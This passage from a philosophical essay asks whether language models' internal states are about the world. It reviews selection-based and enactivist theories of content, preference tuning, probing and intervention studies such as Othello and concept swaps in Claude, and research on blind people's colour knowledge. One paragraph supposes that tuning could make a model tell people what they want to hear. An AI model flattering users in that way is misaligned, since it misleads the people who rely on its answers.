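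The requirement of a function is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that some models meet it, but not that those models understand anything. Some cells in the brain's visual cortex represent edges without understanding what an edge is.

### How training could give a state a job

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compare training with natural selection. A biological trait has the function that selection favoured it for, and they propose that a configuration of weights has the function it serves in reducing the model's errors. The comparison is loose, because natural selection works on a population of different organisms, whereas training repeatedly adjusts one set of weights. In that respect, training is more like how Dretske's rat learned.

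It also matters which errors training reduces. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from any ultimate function it serves by doing so. Similarly, a postal worker's immediate task may be to match codes on envelopes with codes on sacks, but the purpose is to get letters to people.

They make their main argument about the tuning that follows pre-training. In a simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more factually accurate one. A method called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce

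$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)} - \beta \log \frac{p(b)}{p_0(b)}\right)$$

where $a$ is the answer the judges preferred, $b$ is the one they rejected, $p$ is the probability the model now gives an answer and $p_0$ is the probability it gave before tuning. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far tuning can pull the model from its earlier behaviour. Suppose that, when someone asks which country Geneva is in, the model gives "France" a probability of 0.6 and "Switzerland" 0.3. At the start of tuning, $L$ is about 0.69. If tuning swaps the two probabilities, and $\beta$ is 1, $L$ falls to about 0.22.

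The formula doesn't include Geneva's location, which matters only because it affected which answer the judges chose. But according to Coelho Mollo and Millière, that is enough for tuning to favour internal states because they carry information about the world. If the Paris pattern is one of those states, its function is to track where cities are, and it was wrong about Geneva. They add that a model can make such mistakes and still have states that are about the world, much as a frog can when it catches the odd pellet.

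But the judges chose according to what they believed. If they had all thought Geneva was in France, the same formula would have rewarded the wrong answer. So perhaps the Paris pattern's function is to track what judges believe, in which case a model that tells people what they want to hear is working properly. Frogs don't have this problem, because a pellet contains no food even if the frog takes it for food.

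Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that careful judges look things up, so the facts explain the judges' choices and, through those choices, the model's weights. A child who learns geography from a teacher depends on someone else's knowledge in the same way. This reply works only if the judges check the facts. If they reward whatever sounds convincing, the facts no longer explain the weights, so what a model's states are about may depend on how carefully its developers ran the tuning.

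### Prediction without tuning

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about models trained only to predict text. They argue that there are many more ways of describing the world than facts to describe. Suppose a text mentions 1,000 cities and contains 500 kinds of sentence that depend on which country a city is in. A model could memorise 500,000 sentences, or keep track of 1,000 locations and 500 sentence patterns. The second method takes far less storage and also works for sentences the model hasn't seen. Training therefore favours states that track the facts behind the text, at least in restricted domains such as the moves of a board game.

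This explains why such states might develop, but Williams doubts that predicting text gives the model as a whole the task of getting facts right. If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it for a while, people would still write that the capital is Warsaw. A model that completed "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would then predict the text correctly but get the fact wrong. Its answer would be a success under next-token training, but a failure if tuning had instead rewarded true answers.

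Williams allows that a state inside a purely predictive model might still have the function of tracking the world. For example, to imitate someone who is bad at geography, a model might first identify a country's capital and then replace it with a likely mistake. The model's overall task would be to predict text, but one step would involve getting the facts right. In the postal worker's case, by contrast, the immediate task concerns codes and the purpose lies beyond them.

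Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that examples in a prompt can set a task about the world. If a user lists several colour words with their values on a colour scale, the model may learn to supply the value for "cyan". But its weights stay the same, so success does not change the model in any lasting way. It is therefore hard to see this as the kind of selection that gave the frog its habit.

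Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects to putting so much weight on tuning. Models get most of their abilities from pre-training, so it would be odd if a fairly marginal later procedure gave them intentionality. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and meaning are separate matters, since even quite simple animals have states that represent things.

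That seems right, but Grindrod's objection leaves a further difficulty. The Paris pattern probably developed during pre-training, and tuning may hardly have changed it. An old trait can acquire a new function. Feathers, for example, may have evolved for warmth and only later acquired the function of helping birds fly. But natural selection would have removed or altered feathers that made flying harder. To say that tuning gave the Paris pattern a new function, we need some reason to think that tuning would have weakened the pattern if it hadn't helped the model answer accurately.

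### Whether the standard has to come from inside

Barandiaran and Almendros object that a model's loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, is "completely extrinsic" to its operations. But frogs did not decide that catching flies would count as success either. Natural selection favoured catching flies because frogs that did so left more descendants.

An enactivist might answer that the model's standard really belongs to its developers, because developers have purposes and natural selection doesn't. But farmers bred sheepdogs for their own purposes, and a sheepdog's perception of a sheep doesn't get its content from a farmer. Someone else's purpose can explain why a system has certain states without being the source of their content. The enactivist can point out that sheepdogs, unlike language models, were already living animals with needs.

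The dispute is about whether a system must have something to lose in order to make a mistake. A frog that catches only pellets will starve, whereas nothing happens to a model that puts Geneva in France. But a laboratory frog that gets all its food through a tube loses nothing by snapping at a pellet, and the snap is still a mistake. Enactivists can reply that the frog is still a creature that needs food. That is true, but it makes the mistake depend on what snapping is generally for, and a selection theorist can say the same.

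Enactivists could also argue that selection is too common to set a standard. Hard pebbles on a beach outlast soft ones, so the sea in a sense selects for hardness, but a pebble that crumbles hasn't made a mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that nothing on the beach uses a pebble's hardness as a source of information, whereas later steps in a model's calculation may use the Paris pattern that way.

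They also want only what Neander called descriptive normativity, which means that a state can succeed or fail at its function, as a heart can, whether or not the failure is bad for anyone. A frog that catches a pellet has made an error and missed a meal, but when the Paris pattern responds to "Geneva is in France", there may be an error without anything going badly for the model. Self-maintenance therefore plausibly explains why mistakes matter to animals, but enactivists haven't shown that an error must matter to the system to count as an error.

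### Swampman and copied weights

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. The copy, called Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and greets his friends. But it has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so on a strict selection theory its heart isn't for pumping blood and its thoughts aren't about anyone. The organisational theory does better here, because Swampman's heart has a function as soon as it helps keep Swampman alive. Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first.

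Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a similar case, in which a model's random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. They say this Swamp LLM would refer to nothing, although a little tuning would begin to change that. This verdict is easier to accept than the one on Swampman. When Swampman says he is thirsty, we want to credit him with meaning it partly because his body needs water. Swamp LLM has no such need, and its sentences are closer to the ants' accidental "Peano".

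The problem doesn't arise when a trained model is copied onto thousands of computers. The copies have the same weights because training produced the original, much as a young frog has its reflexes because selection favoured its ancestors. The harder case is a model that has had only pre-training but happens to have the same weights as a tuned one. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that some states would be about the world in the tuned model but not in its twin, although both would answer every question in the same way. On this view, having content doesn't give a model an extra ability, so a difference in content alone doesn't show which model understands more.

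### Verdicts on the Paris pattern

The theories give different verdicts on the pattern's response to "Geneva is in France":

| Source of the standard | Model trained only to predict text | Model also tuned for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Biological evolution alone | No mistake, because the pattern has no function | The same |
| Selection that includes learning | A mistake if the pattern's job is to track where cities are | A mistake if tuning kept the pattern because it tracked where cities are |
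| Self-maintenance | No mistake by any standard of the model's own | The same |

On the first and third views, a text-only model's internal states don't represent Paris or anything else, however accurate its answers are. People can still use those states as they use a fuel gauge, and call them wrong when they mislead. On the view that includes learning, a text-only model could represent cities without a camera. Adding a camera might not help, either. CLIP, an OpenAI model, learned to match pictures with captions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gave its states any function beyond matching.

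The view that includes learning also makes the verdict partly empirical. What people write about capitals sometimes differs from the facts, since many write as if Sydney were the capital of Australia. Williams proposes altering a model's internal states to match either the facts or what people write more closely, and seeing which change improves its performance more. Performance would mean predicting text for a purely predictive model, and giving true answers for a model tuned for accuracy. If matching the real capitals helped more, that would be evidence that the states' function is to track the world.

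## What models trained on text represent about the world

The Paris pattern is imaginary, but researchers have spent several years looking for similar patterns in real models. Coelho Mollo and Millière give three conditions for a state to be about something. Two of them are that the state carries information about that thing and that the model uses the information, and experiments can test both fairly directly.

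### Reading a model's activity and changing it

A probe is a small program that researchers train to read one property from a model's internal activity. To look for the Paris pattern, they could run a few thousand sentences about cities through a model, record the numbers in one of its layers for each sentence, and label each recording by whether its sentence is true. They would train the probe on most of the recordings and test it on the rest. If the probe labeled nearly all of the test recordings correctly, they could conclude that the activity contains information about which sentences are true.

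A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. A mechanic might tell how fast an engine is running from the rattle of a loose number plate, but the rattle doesn't drive the car. A powerful probe might also learn some of the geography from its labelled examples rather than from the model.

An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. While the model reads "Paris is in Peru", researchers change its internal activity to match the pattern for a true sentence, then check whether it answers as if Paris were in Peru. They also need to test random changes of the same size as a control, because those might disrupt the answer too.

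### A board game learned from lists of moves

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of the moves doesn't directly show each disc's current colour.

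In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style model to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Its input did not include the board, the disc colours or any indication that C4 is next to C5. They trained a second version on about 140,000 championship games.

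To check that the first model hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained a second model without any games that began with it. The second model predicted an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time.

They then used two kinds of probe to read whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe only multiplies the model's numbers by fixed weights and adds them up, while a nonlinear probe is a small neural network.

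| Model | Illegal predictions | Lowest error, linear probe | Lowest error, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained model is a useful comparison because even random weights preserve some traces of the moves. The nonlinear probe does only slightly better than the linear one on that model, so its success on the trained models can't come from the probe alone.

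For the intervention, suppose that there is a white disc on E6 and the researchers want the model to continue as if it were black. They repeatedly adjust the activity $x$ according to

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probe's reading of the board, $B'$ is the board with a black disc on E6, $L$ measures how far the reading is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. Training normally changes a network's weights to reduce an error. Here the weights stay the same and the activity changes until the probe reads a black disc.

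If the model uses this board to choose moves, its predictions should now fit the altered position. Li and colleagues tested this on 1,000 positions. Judged against the altered boards, the model's original predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors, and the intervention reduced this to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and that the model therefore can't have memorised, the intervention reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

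Li and colleagues concluded that the model didn't represent the board in a simple linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a linear representation by using a probe that classified each disc as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white. The model always predicts a move for whoever plays next, so its prediction depends on which discs belong to that player. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks some information, since the researchers may have looked for it in the wrong form.

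Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the study with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without supervision. The models also learned similar features.

Charles Jin and Martin Rinard studied a model trained on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text showed the grid before and after each program ran but not the steps in between, yet a probe could recover many of those steps from the model's activity. To test whether the probe was computing those steps itself, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant, for example by swapping left and right, and trained new probes to read the steps that would result. The new probes did worse, which suggests that the model's activity already reflected the original meanings.

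Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported a less encouraging case in 2024. They trained models on lists of turns for routes generated on a New York street map between the start and end points of taxi rides. The models nearly always proposed turns that the streets allowed. But the map the researchers reconstructed from these turns included impossible streets, some of them crossing over others like flyovers. The models' routes also got much worse when the researchers forced a few detours. So a model can predict well without an accurate map, and success with Othello doesn't establish that a model has mapped anything else.

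### Colours, maps and dates

Othello is a small world with exact rules, and natural language is much messier. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues studied how BERT, an early language model from Google, represents colour words. According to Li and colleagues, Abdou's team found a geometric connection between BERT's activity and a standard three-dimensional colour space, in which colours that look alike are close together. BERT had learned some of the similarities among colours from text alone, such as that red is more like orange than like blue. A person who has never seen colours could learn those similarities too, so learning them doesn't amount to knowing what red looks like.

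Kim reports that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the geographical coordinates of places and the dates of events from the activity of Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. When they changed the neurons involved, the models reasoned differently about space and time. Kim also describes work by Jack Merullo and colleagues, who found that models get from a country to its capital partly by adding one vector to another. By intervening on this step, they confirmed that the answer depended on it.

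These experiments make it hard to argue that a language model contains only a list of which words occur together. They don't settle what the model's internal states are about. Gurnee and Tegmark had to give the probe the real coordinates of many places before it could read the coordinates of others, so they supplied the connection between the model's numbers and the Earth. The results also don't show whether the states track the facts or what people write, though Williams's proposed test could help settle that.

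### What text leaves out

Some aspects of a word may be easier to learn from text than others. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models rated about 4,400 words. The human ratings came from two existing surveys, one of 829 people and one of 3,500. The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images. Each model received essentially the same instructions as the people and rated the words four times.

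The ratings covered 18 features. Seven were non-sensorimotor, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six concerned the senses, such as how much someone experiences a flower by smelling it. Five concerned movement, such as how much someone experiences a flower with their hands or torso.

People don't fully agree about such things, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's ratings differed more from a person's than two people's ratings differed from each other. The table gives the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model's ratings differed more.

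| Features | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Only GPT-4 had any success on sensory and motor features. The general pattern remained when Xu and colleagues controlled for how concrete the words were, so the pattern wasn't simply due to the models doing better on abstract words like "justice" than on concrete words like "flower".

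Xu and colleagues also examined whether training on images explained GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5. The biggest gains were on features linked to vision in people's ratings, such as how easily someone can picture a thing, as would be expected if it did. A feature's link to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and about 26 per cent of the variation between PaLM and Gemini.

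This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides being trained on images, and Xu and colleagues had limited information about how the companies had trained the models. The ratings for taste also suggest another cause, because they improved greatly even though taste has almost no connection with vision in the human ratings. In the comparison with individual people, GPT-3.5's taste ratings were 2.79 standard deviations further from a person's than people's were from one another's, while GPT-4's were only 0.05 further. More text or a generally better model probably accounts for some of the gains on other features as well.

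Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may rarely write about which muscles they use to pick a flower, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Better descriptions could close the gap only if the first explanation is right, and the experiment doesn't show which one is. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so current models may do better.

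These results are ratings, not measurements of the models' activity. To rate how much people experience "flower" by smelling, a model has to predict what people would say. It could do that well without any sense of smell, just as a florist who can't smell could. Good ratings are therefore evidence that text conveys facts about people's experience, but not that the model has anything like that experience.

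### Whether different models converge

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that as models improve, their representations become more alike, even when one model is trained on photographs and another on text, because they are all approaching the same statistical structure of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

One test by Huh and colleagues compares which items a vision model and a language model place close together. For example, with a thousand captioned photographs, researchers could take a picture of a beagle and find the ten pictures closest to it in the vision model, then take its caption and find the ten closest captions in the language model. If three of these captions belong to three of those pictures, the overlap is 0.3. Averaging over all the photographs gives a score between 0 and 1. Huh and colleagues found higher scores for better language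 models, but the highest was only about 0.16, and they left open whether that counted as strong agreement.

A high score can also arise by chance. Researchers can measure this by shuffling the pairs, so that the beagle's picture goes with a caption about a bridge, and calculating the score again. Kim reports that Fabian Gröger and colleagues made such a correction in 2026 and found that the size of the networks had inflated some of the usual measures. After the correction, much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the agreement between local neighbourhoods remained. So a language model and a vision model may both place beagles near spaniels but place dogs at different distances from bridges.

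Kim argues that the world itself best explains the remaining agreement, because it is the only thing the models' separate training has in common. But people also shape all of the training data. They decide what to photograph and write about, and they sort the results into categories such as dogs, bridges and weddings, so the agreement might partly reflect human interests. A 2025 study by Edamadaka and colleagues, which Kim also cites, partly addresses this objection. It compared models trained on small molecules, inorganic materials and proteins, often with no data in common, and found that the better models had more similar representations. Human interests don't determine how proteins fold, although people still chose which proteins to record and how.

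Many text search systems use a model that turns each document into a single vector, called an embedding. Different models produce embeddings that can't be compared directly. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a system to translate one model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same document embedded by both models. This worked because the two sets of embeddings had a similar shape, much as someone might match two unlabelled maps of the same coastline.

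This is good evidence that different models extract much the same structure from human writing. But like the earlier alignment of word vectors from two languages, it doesn't connect that structure to the things people write about. The comparison with vision models comes closer, since light from actual beagles helped produce the photographs, but the agreement there is much weaker.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

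Most of these studies look for a property that the researchers chose in advance. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked instead for whatever a model was ready to put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated which change to the model's activity would make it more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later on. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts to separate a general readiness to produce a word such as "spider" from effects specific to one sentence.

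Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered 8. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers' method for reading the model's internal activity detected it in the middle layers. When they replaced the spider component with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activity unchanged, the model answered 6.

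The model seems to identify the animal first and then work out how many legs it has. In a larger set of similar questions, replacing the intermediate concept (such as "spider" with "ant") took effect earlier than replacing the answer directly (such as "8" with "6"), by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. If replacing "spider" with "ant" worked because the ant component already contained a little of the answer "6", both replacements should have taken effect at the same depth.

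Replacing "France" with "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent when asked about France's. This is the kind of evidence conceptual-role theorists want, because it suggests that a single internal state takes part in many different inferences. However, the swaps often failed. On 50 two-step questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the new concept 54 per cent of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did so 70 per cent of the time. When Gurnee and colleagues applied 16 questions to countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 if they doubled the strength of the change. Swaps between countries worked best, and swaps between numbers did poorly.

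Some failures may come from the method, which can identify only concepts expressed by a single token. It also produces an unordered list. A list containing "dog", "man" and "bite" doesn't show who bit whom, and much of meaning depends on such relations.

Another of their experiments illustrates why probes aren't enough. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the Spanish component with the French one. Asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was detectable in both kinds of task, but replacing it changed only the answers to the questions.

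A Spanish child can use the subjunctive correctly for years before she can say what it is. The model similarly seems to have one way of handling Spanish for writing it and another for answering questions about it. Whether it appears to understand that the text is Spanish may therefore depend on which of the two is tested.

Anthropic has an interest in its own models, so outside checks are useful. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports reproducing the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but is less sure about the finer details. Because Claude also takes in images, the experiments on Claude can't show how much a text-only model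 could learn about spiders.

### Reports about injected concepts

Lindsey's experiment with "telescopes" tested whether a model could report a concept added to its activity. Gurnee and colleagues repeated it with their own method, telling the model that somebody might have implanted a thought and asking what it noticed. When they added the component for "lightning" while the model read the question, it reported lightning. It named the right concept in most such trials.

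The word "lightning" appeared only at the point in the answer where the model was naming the thought. The result would be less impressive if the added component had simply made the model say the word anywhere, since the researchers had selected components that make a model more likely to say particular words.

Lindsey also tested whether a model's reports depend on its earlier activity or only on the text in front of it. As Kim describes the experiment, Lindsey inserted a word that the model hadn't produced into its answer. When asked about the word, the model reported that it was unintended. When Lindsey also added the corresponding concept to the model's activity from before the answer, the model reported the word as its own. The reports therefore depended on more than the visible text, although the second was wrong, because the model hadn't chosen the word.

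Other studies test whether models can describe their own behaviour. According to Kim, Felix Binder and colleagues found that models could sometimes predict their own answers to simple tasks better than other models could. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as inclined to take risks, although no training text had described them that way. Song and colleagues looked for such self-knowledge about language and did not find it.

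The successful reports are unusual among a model's sentences. When a model writes that water boils at 100 degrees, any connection between the sentence and water may come from people who wrote about water. Nobody had written about what was happening inside Claude when a researcher added the concept "lightning". If the report is about that state, its connection to the state comes from the model itself. The word "lightning" still gets its English meaning from other people, and Kim notes that the experiments don't show that the model represents its own state as a state. The added concept might produce the right word without any such representation.

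### What the structure is evidence for

For Othello, a model may only have to get the structure right. The random games in Li and colleagues' study never took place on a physical board, and if the model represented the board as a mirror image of ours, it would still be playing the same game. But a mirror image of the world map would wrongly put New York west of Los Angeles. Structure can therefore provide much of what it takes to understand a game or a number system, while understanding a word like "New York" also requires something that connects it with the city.

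Externalists think that the history of the word "New York" is enough to make it refer, so they didn't need the experiments to conclude that it does. They can still take the evidence of a map as a reason to think that the model has some grasp of what the word refers to. For someone who explains content by function, the interventions are evidence that later steps in the model's calculation use the map, but no one has yet shown that this use is the map's function.

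Harnad can accept that text gives a model a structure resembling the world, which he had considered possible, and still say that the model can't directly pick out a mushroom. Searle can accept the structure too, since he would say the man in the room could copy out the whole Othello board without knowing it was there. But neither can fairly say that the models only match the surface forms of words, because the swap from "spider" to "ant" changed neither the question nor any word the model had read.

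Enactivists can accept every result in these studies, because none of the experiments gave a model anything to lose. One experiment might seem to be an exception. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model a series of choices between A and B, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. The model repeated the choice when told it was happy and switched when told it was sad. Swapping the components for repeating and switching reversed this behavior.

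An animal that has just found food might behave the same way, but the food was good for the animal before anyone described it as good. The model treated the outcome as good only because a sentence called it happy. In their commentary on the paper, researchers from Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems could have welfare, say that when people think of something as good or bad, the thought doesn't itself feel good or bad. They do find it suggestive that "BUT" became active inside a model when researchers made it begin an answer that went against its usual preferences. Dehaene and colleagues also mention that the model has no body that could produce signals of pleasure or pain. It can represent thirst well enough to tell the walker to drink, but its own condition stays the same whether or not the walker drinks.

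## What people who lack a sense or cannot move understand

Like text-only models, people born without a sense have words for things they have never perceived. In the 17th century, the philosopher John Locke argued that no explanation could give a blind person an understanding of colour. Locke thought a blind man who heard that marigolds are yellow could repeat it while believing that "yellow" described their texture. The psychologist Marina Bedny and her colleagues at Johns Hopkins University have tested what people blind from birth actually know.

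### Animals

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) compared 20 people born blind with two sighted groups, of 20 and 35 people. The blind participants read the names of animals in Braille. They ranked some by size and by height, and sorted 30 of them into piles by shape, then skin texture, then colour. The table compares their piles with those of sighted people. The last column measures how consistently sighted people described their own piles, from 0 if no two people used the same words to 1 if everyone did.

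| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Consistency of sighted people's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, although it is the easiest of the three to put into words. They should have done best on it if they learned about appearance mainly by remembering what sighted people told them. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. For example, half of the blind participants said hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, but most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Most sighted people said sharks have skin, whereas 55 per cent of the blind participants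 said, correctly, that they have scales, which are too fine to see easily.

The evidence for inference is good, but the argument against learning from descriptions is weaker. Colours may be easy to describe but seldom described, since two sighted people have little reason to tell each other that a polar bear is white. Locke also suggested that a blind person who had felt other shapes could learn a statue's shape from a description, but not its colour. Kim and colleagues say their results can't fully rule out learning from descriptions.

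Individuals also differed in ways that the similar averages do not show. When participants ranked animals by size, sighted participants agreed with a separate sighted group's ranking 81 per cent of the time on average, and blind participants 50 per cent. Both groups knew that elephants are bigger than cows, but only the sighted group consistently ranked bears above cows.

### Why things have the colours they do

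Understanding colour is different from knowing what colour an object is. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) examined both. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that only half of the 20 blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with practically all of the 19 sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and neither expected this of two books.

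The researchers also made up objects that nobody could have heard described. Participants imagined an island whose inhabitants used green gems for power and a yellow device for spraying chemicals around the home, then judged whether the next gem or device would be the same colour. Blind and sighted participants gave similar answers, and similar explanations of why real things have their colours. One blind participant, according to Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022), thought polar bears were black and explained that this would help them absorb heat and stay warm. The participant was wrong about the colour but reasoned that colour affects how much heat an animal absorbs. Locke's blind man, who thought yellow was a texture, couldn't have reasoned this way.

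Blind children start to use words such as "look" and "see" appropriately from an early age. In a 1985 study, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found that Kelli, a blind four-year-old, knew that only the eyes can perceive colour. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) notes some narrow gaps, such as fewer words for things people see but never touch, like the moon. Blind adults judge how similar "sparkle" and "glimpse" are to other words almost exactly as sighted people do, according to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*.

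### The same questions for GPT-4

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, and many colours would be useful for only one object in each pair. For example, a fairy tale book was paired with an instruction manual, and fruit sweets with painkillers.

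All three gave more colours to things like the fairy tale book. The next table gives the correlations for individuals' answers about all the objects, then for the average difference within each pair, such as how many more colours the fairy tale book had than the manual.

| Comparison | All objects | Differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind with sighted | 0.59 | 0.51 |
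| GPT-4 with blind | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 with sighted | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Hauptman and colleagues think the second column suggests that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colourfulness in partly different ways, because the blind participants' differences reliably matched those of sighted people and GPT-4's didn't. But 30 pairs are too few to conclude much from the gap between 0.51 and 0.23. GPT-4 also agreed with the blind participants slightly better than the sighted participants did, which might equally suggest that blind people and GPT-4 learn in similar ways.

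To explain an answer about fairy tale books, a sighted participant said, "The ones we own are colorful." A blind participant said that the books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4 gave a similar reason, that colourful illustrations make the stories more engaging. It also wrote of instruction manuals that "Most I've seen" usually have a base colour, an accent colour and black text, even though it had never seen one. Most people who write about manuals can see, and the model had picked up their way of justifying an answer along with the answer.

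Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 reasons about why objects are colourful or relies on having read far more than any person could. It can state arbitrary facts that blind people often don't know, such as that axolotls are pink. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues, in the study of word ratings, treated GPT-4 as trained on images too. If the version Hauptman and colleagues tested was also trained on images, their results are weaker evidence of what a model can learn from text alone.

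### Understanding "kick" and "hand over"

Some psychologists think that people understand sentences about actions partly by simulating the actions, using the same brain systems that control movement. Brain imaging gives this some support. *Seeking a bridge between language and motor cortices* lists studies in which words for bodily actions activated areas involved in movement and sensation, though it adds that researchers disagree about what the activation means. It might be part of understanding the word, or it might be a result of understanding it, as when reading about a lemon makes someone's mouth water.

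A well-known behavioural study seemed to show that movement and understanding were closely linked. In 2002, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people whether sentences made sense and had them answer by moving a hand either towards their body or away from it. People answered faster when the movement matched the sentence, for example when they moved towards themselves after reading "Art handed you the pen". This became known as the action-sentence compatibility effect. In the first experiment, with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds, or almost 9 per cent of the average response time.

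Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, tried to reproduce the effect in 18 laboratories. Glenberg and Kaschak both took part. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance and decided that an effect below about 50 milliseconds would be too small to be interesting. After exclusions they had 1,278 participants, 903 of them in laboratories that tested native English speakers. Participants heard each sentence while holding down a key in the middle of a sideways keyboard. If the sentence made sense, they let go and pressed a key nearer to them or further away, depending on the colour of a square on the screen.

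No laboratory found a reliable effect. The native speakers took about 1,935 milliseconds on average to lift their finger whether or not the direction matched the sentence, and the researchers ruled out an average effect of more than about half a per cent.

*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* objects that the averages conceal two groups of results in almost every laboratory, one in which matching sped up responses and one in which it slowed them, and suggests that the complicated procedure may be responsible. The original claim was that matching makes people faster, and a mixture of faster and slower responses doesn't support that, though a simpler procedure might reveal something. Morey and colleagues say that their result undermines one kind of evidence for motor simulation and has no clear implications for brain imaging or for quite different behavioural experiments.

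Even a successful replication wouldn't have shown that people need the motor system to understand the sentences. Testing that requires studying people whose motor system doesn't work normally. Garcea, Dombovy and Mahon (2013), in *Preserved Tool Knowledge in the Context of Impaired Action Knowledge*, tested a 47-year-old man with a large brain lesion that had paralysed his right arm and leg. His knowledge of actions was impaired, but he still knew about tools. This is good evidence that an adult can keep a concept of a hammer without being able to recall the movements. But he had moved normally for decades, so his case doesn't show whether someone could learn the concept without that experience.

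### Children whose arms have never moved normally

In *Embodied language and early motor restriction*, Kadieva, Blagoveshchensky and colleagues (2026) review their own studies of children with one of two conditions that limit arm movement from birth. One is damage to the nerves of an arm during delivery. The other is stiff joints and weak muscles, caused by the baby hardly moving in the womb.

These children had more trouble than their peers with naming actions and with matching actions to objects, such as "switching on a light" with a bulb. Those with both arms affected did worse at the matching than those with only one arm affected. The researchers also recorded the children's brain activity while an unexpected word interrupted a series of repeated sounds. Such an interruption normally produces an automatic brain response within about a quarter of a second. In these children, the response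 was late and weak for hand-action verbs but normal for leg-action verbs.

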